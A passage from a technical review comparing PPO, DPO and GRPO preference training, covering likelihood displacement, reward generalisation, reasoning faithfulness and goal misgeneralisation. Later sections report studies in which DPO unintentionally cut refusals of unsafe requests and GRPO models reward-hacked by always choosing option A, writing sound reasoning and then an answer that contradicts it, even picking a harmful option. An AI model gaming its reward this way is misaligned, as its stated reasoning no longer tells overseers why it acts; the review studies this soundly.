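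In a neural network, answers share parameters, so training on one answer can change the score of another. Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible answers. Each prompt had one best answer, and the dataset compared only some of the others. DPO raised some unseen answers above their probability under the reference model, one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen answers too highly, but PPO kept their probability low and learned the best answers. Xu and colleagues report results for one dataset, with no average over repeated runs, so the experiment doesn't show how often DPO raises the probability of unseen answers.

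They credit the KL penalty with protecting PPO, but the penalty is weak on its own. At PPO's optimum, an answer keeps its reference probability if its reward equals $\beta \log Z(x)$. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the value they used for language models, a reward only 0.07 above that level raises an answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO's success must also have depended on the reward model scoring the best answers even higher.

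### Why does the chosen answer become less likely?

In several of the experiments described so far, DPO made both the chosen and the rejected answer less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability has to go to other answers. The displacement is benign if those answers are about as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse.

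To find the cause, the researchers reduced the problem to training on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned the models on the chosen words, then ran DPO on a single random prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability during training, averaged over the ten runs, and some of the words that gained probability.

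| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | A variant of "no", variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Variants of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Variants of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
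| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Variants of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went to other spellings of the chosen word, which is harmless. But when they meant nearly the same thing, some of it went to words with the opposite meaning. Tajwar and colleagues had attributed falling probabilities partly to the limited capacity of small models, but the largest fall here occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a single example, so limited capacity cannot be the whole explanation.

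The cause is how a model scores words. It summarises the text so far in a vector called the hidden state, then scores each word in its vocabulary by how well that word's vector matches the hidden state. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two vectors are similar, the subtraction leaves only a small remainder, which can point in an unexpected direction.

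Suppose the vectors are (−1, 1) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 1) for "Yes", where the first number stands for agreement. "No" minus "Never" is (1, 0), which points towards agreement. Moving the hidden state one unit in that direction raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers that of "No" by 1 and lowers that of "Never" by 2.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | Ratio of "No" to "Never" |
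|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 10% | 5% | 8.5 |
| After one unit | 68% | 3% | 29% | 23 |
| After two units | 24% | 0.4% | 76% | 63 |

The DPO loss falls at each step because "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", but "Yes" ends up the most likely answer. The numbers are invented, and real training also changes the word vectors, which the researchers account for in their analysis.

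For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states. If $h^+_k$ and $h^-_k$ are the hidden states from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen and rejected answers, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_k h^-_k \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h^+_k \Big\|^2,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. They ranked UltraFeedback's pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the group's score, the further the probability of its chosen answers fell, and the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen answers more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the fall. Pairs with high scores often had a rejected answer longer than the chosen one.

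These results support Tajwar and colleagues' suggestion that the contrast between UltraFeedback's paired answers helped the chosen ones become more likely. Using IPO led to similar displacement.

### How DPO made two models less safe

Razin and colleagues then tried to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, though both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, that answer was preferred. Otherwise, a reward model chose between them.

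DPO reduced refusals when it was meant to increase them. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts held back for testing.

For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO mostly raised the probability of one refusal relative to another, as it did with "No" and "Never". Label errors were not the main problem, since the results were similar when the researchers picked the winner at random in pairs with two refusals or none. The refusal rate also fell when they trained only on pairs with two refusals or only on pairs with none.

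Two remedies worked. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer prevented the drop but raised refusals less. DPO also caused no displacement when it trained on human-labeled answers from a variety of other models.

That last result complicates the advice from Xu and from Tang that DPO's data should resemble the starting model's own answers. Such data keeps training close to what the model writes, but two answers from one model to the same prompt can be very alike, and similar pairs cause displacement. The refusal experiment used the models' own answers, though only ones sampled before training, and still went badly. Developers who sample pairs from the policy therefore also need to check that the two answers differ in the quality they care about.

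The SafeRLHF experiments by Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. DPO's answers became much safer when training left out the pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe. PPO's answers were already 99.5% safe with all the pairs, and leaving out the same-type pairs lowered this to 94.9%. It also lowered PPO's helpfulness score from 1.69 to −8.04, because the reward model had learned only about safety and the policy often refused to answer. The same-type pairs thus made DPO less safe but helped PPO's reward model learn about helpfulness. The unfiltered PPO and DPO runs started from different models, so the directions of these changes matter more than their sizes.

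### Is the loss or the data at fault?

Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's drift towards unseen answers to the narrow coverage of the preference data. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the loss is also a cause, because DPO can minimise it just by making the rejected answer less likely. This is especially easy when the rejected answer's probability is already small. If the chosen and rejected answers start at probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, lowering the rejected answer's probability by 0.05 doubles the ratio between them. The chosen answer's probability would have to rise to 0.8 to do the same.

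Their variant, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected answer with a mixture:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture never falls below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected answer's probability can at most double the ratio. Any further improvement must come from the chosen answer. For a single pair, the chosen answer therefore keeps at least half its starting probability as long as every training step lowers the loss.

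Researchers compared ordinary DPO with Bounded-DPO by training a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes. With ordinary DPO, the chosen and rejected answers both became less likely. With Bounded-DPO, the chosen answers became more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and the policy stayed closer to the reference model. Both methods used the same pairs, so the loss must be part of the cause of the difference.

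A hundred passes over so little data is an extreme test, and Bounded-DPO's benefit in ordinary training was small. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, Bounded-DPO scored 27.2 compared with DPO's 25.3 on the small model, and 74.3 compared with 72.7 on a 7-billion-parameter model. Each result comes from a single run. DPO's 25.3 was also higher than the fine-tuned starting model's 23.0, so DPO still improved instruction following despite any displacement.

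The explanations from Cho and from Razin are compatible, since either changing the loss or choosing more distinct pairs is enough to prevent displacement. Displacement therefore seems to need both a loss that allows the chosen answer's probability to fall and pairs whose similarity lowers it. The softmax calculation above supports this, because the DPO loss alone never made the chosen answer less likely when each answer had its own score.

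### What do sampling and the KL penalty change?

PPO and GRPO also push some answers down, and because answers share parameters, an update can make an unrelated answer more likely. However, the policy will soon write that answer during training, and its reward can then be used to correct the mistake. In the example with invented vectors, "Yes" begins at 5%, so about a third of groups of eight answers contain at least one "Yes". Once its probability rises to 29%, 94% of groups contain one. If "Yes" earns a low reward, training makes it less likely again. Offline DPO never trains on "Yes" because the word is not in its pair.

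This correction depends on the reward being accurate. A sound checking program scores unusual answers as reliably as common ones, but a reward model may not. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, the reward model was little better than chance at ranking answers unlike its training data.

A KL penalty gives further protection, and Xu and colleagues measured its effect on PPO by varying $\beta$. The table shows a separate reward model's score on HH-RLHF and the average share of APPS programming problems solved in five attempts. DPO has no result at $\beta = 0$ because its loss would be constant.

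| | β = 0 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, HH-RLHF | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO, HH-RLHF | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| PPO, APPS | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| DPO, APPS | – | 12.6% | 12.0% | 12.3% |

PPO scored only slightly lower without any penalty, and still higher than DPO did at any setting. Most of its advantage in these tests must therefore come from something else, such as scoring fresh answers. However, the measures are averages and could miss rare but harmful answers. GRPO runs without a KL term, including Li's, rely on sampling alone.

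None of these studies repeated the refusal experiment with PPO or GRPO. PPO's high safety rate on SafeRLHF suggests it would avoid the collapse, but SafeRLHF used different prompts and preference pairs.

### How well does each method judge answers to new prompts?

Even PPO and GRPO sample answers only to the prompts in their training set, so all three methods have to generalise to new prompts. One way to study this is to compare the explicit reward model that PPO uses with DPO's implicit reward. Both are learned from the preference pairs, and both can rank two answers to a prompt that neither was trained on.

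In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit and explicit rewards using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena or HH-RLHF, then tested them on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On the same dataset, the two rewards were equally good, and the explicit reward was ahead in 52% of experiments. On the other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90% of experiments. The implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3% on average and by 7% at most.

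The other datasets differed in both prompts and answers, so the team also tested each change separately with the smallest model. To test new prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To test new answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 8B write the answers, which GPT-4 labelled. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both tests.

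These results concern judging answers, and Tang and colleagues found that a policy can rank answers well but write poor ones. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested how each reward affects a trained policy. They ran two rounds of iterative DPO on new prompts, using either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward to label the answers. Both runs started from a DPO model with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The win rate rose to 13.9% with the explicit reward model's labels and 11.1% with the implicit reward's. Since both runs used the same loss and prompts, the more accurate reward produced the better policy.

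### Why is the implicit reward less reliable?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that using the same model to write and score answers does not necessarily make DPO's implicit reward harder to learn, even if writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one. The implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed, not on how high it is. With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy can score every correct answer one point above every wrong one while making correct answers at most 22,000 times as likely as before. If the reference model writes a correct answer once in a trillion attempts, the policy would still do so only about once in 45 million.

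They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. On test networks, a 1-billion-parameter model's implicit reward ranked the valid route above an invalid one 99.3% of the time, versus 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the same model could not write any valid routes. Swamy and colleagues also appeal to a gap between generation and verification, but this experiment does not settle their argument, which is about how much data each method needs to find a good policy.

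Razin and colleagues trace the weakness to wording instead. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of the answer, so two answers with similar hidden states get similar scores. The implicit reward sums the log-ratios of the answer's specific tokens, so training that raises the reward of "The total is 102" may not raise the reward of "Altogether that makes 102", and may even lower it.

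One comparison used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback. The explicit reward model was usually more accurate than DPO's implicit reward on paraphrased or translated test answers, and often on the original answers too. On two mathematics datasets and one programming dataset, the implicit reward was at least as accurate. A change in the wording of answers therefore hurt DPO's reward more than a change in the subject of the prompts.

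This partly conflicts with Lin and colleagues, who found that the explicit reward model did better on almost every new dataset. The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference. Their datasets covered chat, questions and summaries, where the wording of good answers may vary widely, and they did not train or test on mathematics or programming. Their move from Reddit posts to news articles also changed the vocabulary of the summaries as well as the prompts. The two studies support using an explicit reward model when answers may differ in style, but not a general rule that the implicit reward fails on unfamiliar subjects.

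Xu and colleagues compare PPO and DPO on narrower data more directly, by training both on only one set of helpfulness conversations from HH-RLHF. PPO's score fell from 0.718 with the full dataset to 0.602, and DPO's fell from 0.615 to 0.544. The starting model scored 0.532, so PPO kept 38% of its gain over that model and DPO kept 14%. The narrower dataset also had fewer pairs, so the drops reflect both narrower coverage and less data.

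### Do gains from training carry over to other tasks?

Li tested whether the differences among models trained on GSM8K, the school maths problems, carried over to other tasks. On GSM8K, the best and worst methods were 19.3 points apart at 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows the same models' scores on MATH, which has harder problems, and on three tests of general knowledge and common sense. A dash means Li did not report a score.

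| | MATH | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of the last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 46.76 | 68.23 | 62.90 | 59.30 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.04 | 46.16 | 68.16 | 62.90 | 59.08 |
| DPO | 26.50 | 46.67 | 68.38 | 62.67 | 59.24 |
| IPO | – | 46.76 | 68.36 | 62.67 | 59.26 |
| KTO | 26.64 | 47.01 | 68.25 | 63.06 | 59.44 |
| SimPO | 26.72 | 46.08 | 68.37 | 62.59 | 59.01 |
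| GRPO | 26.58 | 46.67 | 68.23 | 63.54 | 59.48 |
| Gap between best and worst method | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.47 |

GRPO led DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K, but by only 0.08 on MATH and 0.24 on the general average. Li points out that GRPO also fell from first on GSM8K to fourth on MATH, while SimPO rose from last to second. These changes in rank are probably noise, because MATH has 5,000 problems and the standard error of each score is therefore about 0.6 points, more than the entire gap between the best and worst methods.

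The results were similar at 7 billion parameters, although Li did not train GRPO at that size. The offline methods were up to 9.4 points apart on GSM8K and at most 0.71 apart on the general average. DPO scored 68.7 and the starting model 68.9.

Li's evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that the choice of algorithm is irrelevant outside the training distribution. The paper gives no starting score on MATH, so readers cannot tell whether all the methods improved the model equally or none of them improved it. The general benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, and the scoring software compares the probabilities that a model gives to the options. Because the model writes no answer, these tests would not reveal changes in length, style or willingness to refuse. All the models also trained on one narrow set of problems, and part of what they learned was how to present the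 final number, which would help little on other tests.

This test did not include PPO, but in the chat experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, GRPO's lead over PPO also came mostly from benchmarks similar to the training prompts.

Li's finding that DPO barely changed general abilities is compatible with the fall in refusals in *Unintentional Unalignment*, which trained models on pairs of very similar answers and then tested their written replies to new prompts of the same kind. A model can become much more willing to comply with unsafe requests and still answer multiple-choice science questions correctly.

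## What changes in the model besides the rewarded behaviour?

PPO, DPO and GRPO can change how varied a model's answers are, even when the reward does not measure variety. There is little evidence that the algorithms produce different internal mechanisms, and no experiment appears to compare the goals a model acquires under all three. Most of the studies below changed the data or the reward along with the algorithm, so they cannot show that the algorithm alone caused a difference.

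### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Ivison and colleagues found that PPO models reasoned step by step more often than DPO models, but a model's written reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025) compared the faithfulness of GRPO and DPO models in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained instruct versions of Qwen2.5 at four sizes on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. DPO used about 1,200 preference pairs, and GRPO used a similar number of questions with four sampled answers to each.

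Two models assessed the faithfulness of the trained model's reasoning. One checked whether a reference solution followed logically from that reasoning (entailment), and the other, Gemma 3 27B, rated its coherence and correctness.

| Model size | Algorithm | Correct answers | Entailment score | Judge's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | DPO | 31.5% | 0.313 | 0.134 |
| 1.5 billion | GRPO | 25.0% | 0.476 | 0.120 |
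| 14 billion | DPO | 74.0% | 0.314 | 0.576 |
| 14 billion | GRPO | 75.5% | 0.491 | 0.748 |

Both algorithms did worse at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, with accuracy falling to 16.5% for DPO and 5.5% for GRPO. The researchers attribute this to using the same training settings at every size. At 7 billion, GRPO reached 72.0% accuracy and DPO 43.5%, and GRPO also scored higher on both faithfulness measures.

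In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiments, GRPO's lead in entailment was almost as large in the smallest model as in the largest. Their conclusion that GRPO's advantage in faithfulness appears only in larger models is therefore true of the judge's ratings but not of entailment.

Neither score shows why a model gave its answer, because both are based only on the text. A model could settle on an answer first and then write a sound solution to go with it. A direct test would be to cut the reasoning short, or insert a mistake, and check whether the answer changes.

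The two algorithms also had different training signals. GRPO partly rewarded better reasoning, since one of its four rewards was for consistent numbers in the reasoning, while DPO learned from preference pairs in a separate dataset. The comparison does not include the models before training, so it cannot show whether either algorithm made their reasoning more faithful.

### Following a text that contradicts memory

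Suppose a model has memorised that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the prompt contains a text that places it in Rome. The model can answer from the text or from memory. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, Gupta and Gupta (2026) examined how training changes that choice. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and tested it on 1,089 facts it already knew, each paired with a text that contradicted the fact. The table shows how often the model gave the text's answer, as a share of the cases where it gave either that answer or the memorised one.

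| Training | Followed the text |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| GRPO, rewarded for correct answers | 56.9% |
| The same, with a prompt that stresses the evidence | 59.5% |
| GRPO, with an added reward for citations | 56.3% |
| GRPO, with an added reward for answers that the text makes more likely | 57.7% |
| GRPO, rewarded for the text's answer in conflicts | 56.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning without conflicts | 58.3% |
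| Supervised fine-tuning on a mixture of examples | 60.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning mainly on conflicts | 62.0% |
| DPO on pairs about conflicts | 64.6% |

The researchers repeated some of the training four times. The average gain was 9.2 points for DPO, 6.3 for fine-tuning mainly on conflicts, and 0.6 and 1.7 for the first two versions of GRPO. Neither GRPO gain was clearly different from zero. DPO's gain was much larger on ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied its training pairs, where the rate rose from 58.6% to 96.4%. Four other models, with up to 7 billion parameters, also reached at least 94% on ConFiQA.

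The training signals were very different. GRPO was trained on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting texts, except in the version trained on conflicts. The basic reward for a correct answer was the same whether the model had read the answer or remembered it. DPO and the conflict fine-tuning used examples that taught the model to prefer the text. Gupta and Gupta therefore present the results as a comparison of complete training recipes, not of algorithms. The GRPO signal closest to DPO's was the reward for giving the text's answer in conflicts, which produced a gain of less than a point in a single run.

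GRPO improved what it was rewarded for, raising the word overlap between its answers and the correct HotpotQA answers from 0.442 to 0.563. DPO left that score unchanged in the 1.5-billion-parameter model but lowered it from 0.566 to 0.536 in the 3-billion-parameter model, so learning to follow the text sometimes worsened ordinary question answering.

### Why did GRPO gain so little?

GRPO can reinforce an answer only if the model writes it. On the training questions, 38.0% of groups of eight answers contained the text's answer, and 61.3% of groups gave no learning signal because their rewards were equal. DPO avoids this problem because its pairs already contain the wanted answer.

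To test this explanation, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 200 examples. This raised the share of groups containing the text's answer to 45.3% and made the model follow the text 2.3 points more often. GRPO then added only 0.1 points. Sampling the wanted answer more often was therefore not enough, at least with an increase this small. In about 62% of groups, all answers still received the same reward, so GRPO had no more differences in reward to learn from than before.

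The reward may have limited GRPO as much as the sampling did. On the test facts, 97.8% of groups already contained the text's answer, so the model could easily produce it in a conflict, but most versions of GRPO included no conflicts in training. Gupta and Gupta cite other studies in which reinforcement learning improved the use of evidence by rewarding it directly, so their result does not show a general limit of GRPO.

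### Do the trained models work differently inside?

In the same study, the researchers looked for parts of the network that affect whether the model answers from the text or from memory. They focused on attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model has 336. The researchers disabled one head at a time, measured how much this weakened the model's preference for the text's answer, and listed the eight heads with the largest effect. They repeated the search for six of the trained models.

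Each trained model shared seven or eight of its top eight conflict heads with the starting model. Two random sets of eight would share about 0.2 heads on average. In the 3-billion-parameter model, all eight matched after every kind of training tested. The overlap was specific to the task, since none of these heads were among the top eight identified by a test of recalling facts from memory. Disabling the eight conflict heads reversed the model's preference in 84.3% of conflict cases but only 0.8% of recall cases.

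A second test used the network's activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Before any training, the researchers subtracted the average activations when the model followed memory from the average when it followed the text. This gave them a direction they could add to or subtract from a model's activations. In the table, the control is a random direction of the same size, and the percentages are shares of all the known facts tested, including those where the model gave neither answer.

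| Model and change | Control | Starting model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, direction added | 46.0% | 56.9% |
| After DPO, direction subtracted | 70.1% | 42.5% |
| After conflict fine-tuning, direction subtracted | 67.2% | 26.7% |

Adding the direction to the untrained model reproduced 35% of DPO's gain without noticeable side effects. The direction stayed almost unchanged during DPO training while the model learned to follow the text.

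These results suggest that DPO and fine-tuning mostly strengthened a mechanism the model already had. The subtraction is less precise evidence than the head test because it also increased how often the DPO model gave neither answer. For GRPO, the overlap in heads is weak evidence because the behaviour hardly changed. The study covered one behaviour and did not include PPO, and it may have missed changes in other parts of the networks.

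The size of the change to a model's parameters would not reveal such differences. Two models trained with supervised fine-tuning had larger parameter changes, relative to the starting values, than the DPO models, but their behaviour changed less.

### Do the algorithms make answers less varied?

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) provide the closest comparison on shared preference data in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with each algorithm on the same human preferences between pairs of Reddit post summaries. PPO and GRPO learned from these preferences through a reward model. Each resulting model then wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles.

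The table shows how much summaries of the same article differed in meaning, measured as one minus their average similarity. The rows differ in the fine-tuning done before preference training. The last row also used different preferences, with a larger model's answers always counted as better than the original news summaries.

| Fine-tuning data | Fine-tuned only | PPO | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
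| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Reddit and news | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| News, with the larger model's answers | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

GRPO's summaries were the most varied, or tied for most varied, in every row. The ranking of PPO and DPO changed with the data. PPO's summaries were the least varied of all in the first row, although Karouzos and colleagues state that online reinforcement learning preserves diversity. Quality does not explain the differences in that row, since each method's summaries beat human summaries in 58–60% of comparisons judged by a language model.

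DPO's summaries were more varied than GRPO's in wording but less varied in meaning. In the first row, DPO scored 0.75 for variety in wording, GRPO 0.68 and PPO 0.63. These are single figures for one model, and DPO's learning rate was ten times that of GRPO and PPO, so the rankings may depend on tuning.

Some of a model's variety may come from bad answers, so losing variety is not always a loss. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore counted only answers that were both different and usable in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. In their programming test, they asked already released models to write 32 programs for each of 108 open-ended tasks, and counted the programs that ran without errors and gave different outputs. Models trained on preferences produced more of these than models with only supervised fine-tuning, because many more of their programs worked.

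Shypula and colleagues found that the difference between DPO and reinforcement learning was small and not significant in programming. In creative writing, models trained with PPO or GRPO did moderately better than those trained with DPO. But the models' developers had not used identical data, and the study counted a model trained with DPO and then PPO as a PPO model, so it cannot isolate the effect of the algorithm.

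With a verifiable reward, GRPO can narrow the range of correct solutions a model produces. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) compares GRPO with a method designed to spread probability evenly over all correct solutions. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two were about equally accurate on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts the new method solved 3.5 percentage points more problems. This result comes from the new method's developers. It fits the theory that rewarding only correctness does not favour keeping several correct solutions.

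### Which goal does a model learn when two fit the reward?

A reward can be accurate on every training example and still fit more than one goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. In a well-known example, an agent trained on game levels with a coin at the far end still ran to the end when the coin was moved.

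Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, built a similar test for language models trained with GRPO. They turned GSM8K problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A, so the model could earn the reward by solving the problem or by choosing A. They trained control models on the same questions with the options shuffled, and tested all models on questions with shuffled options.

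Many of the ten models learned to choose A. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose it on 99% of test questions and got 26% right, while its control chose it on 33% and got 67% right. Llama-3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right, compared with 82% for its control. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems. This may be because they solved so many from the start that few groups had unequal rewards, but Llama-3.1-8B was also capable and still learned to choose A. The first stage of training asked for a letter without reasoning, which may have made this shortcut easier to learn.

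Some models continued to solve the problem in writing and then chose A anyway. A GPT-4.1-mini judge estimated how often the reasoning supported the correct solution but the chosen option was wrong:

| Model | Shuffled training | Answer always at A | After 200 further steps on shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% | 10.1% | 1.2% |
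| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 11.1% |

A stricter check for the correct number in the reasoning gave lower figures, such as 19.3% for Qwen2.5-3B after training with the answer always at A. Under both checks, models sometimes reasoned well but gave an answer that didn't follow from their reasoning. The judge Mohammadi and colleagues used to measure faithfulness could rate such reasoning highly because it assessed the quality of the text, not its effect on the answer.

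The habit of choosing option A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% for the control. On one prompt that offered a harmful option and an honest one, it picked the harmful option in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. The model had therefore learned to favour a position rather than harm. This effect is much narrower than the general misbehaviour that some researchers have linked to reward hacking. No study appears to have compared how far such misbehaviour spreads under PPO, DPO and GRPO.

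In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) partly explain which goal a model ends up with. They treat the model as a mixture of simpler policies and prove that, under idealised reinforcement learning, the more common of two equally rewarded policies increases its share relative to the other. Suppose a model solves the problem 30% of the time, uses an equally successful shortcut 40% of the time and fails the other 30%. Their equations predict that when failures have dropped to 1%, the shortcut will account for 71% of answers and real solutions for 28%. Moya and colleagues saw the same kind of feedback when GRPO made copying hints more common.

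No one appears to have run a version of the option-A test with PPO or DPO. PPO would receive the same reward as GRPO, so it could learn the same shortcut. If researchers made DPO pairs from these questions, every pair would directly favour an answer that selects A over one that doesn't, so DPO might learn the shortcut even faster. It is unknown whether the algorithms differ in how often they lead to the shortcut.

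### Why benchmark scores cannot settle the question

A benchmark can reveal which goal a model has learned only if it includes cases where the possible goals require different answers. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) demonstrates this with a simulated mouse whose cheese is usually in the corner of a maze. Agents performed well on levels where the cheese was in the corner. Only levels with the cheese elsewhere showed which agents had learned to go to the corner rather than find the cheese.

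In an extreme case, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to act as one of two characters, chosen about equally often. "Alice" answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labelled A then raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%. On the same questions with label B, accuracy fell from 40% to zero, because the model now always answered as Alice. A benchmark of questions labelled A would have shown only the improvement.

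In the option-A test, Qwen2.5-1.5B often still reached the correct number in its reasoning, so its 26% accuracy is not good evidence that it lost mathematical ability. The nearly equal scores of Li's DPO and GRPO models on other benchmarks likewise do not show that they learned the same goals.

A model can pass a test designed to separate two goals and still use a shortcut on other tasks. After further training with shuffled options, some of the option-A models went back to choosing correct answers in mathematics. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B models still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, which were not included in the corrective training.
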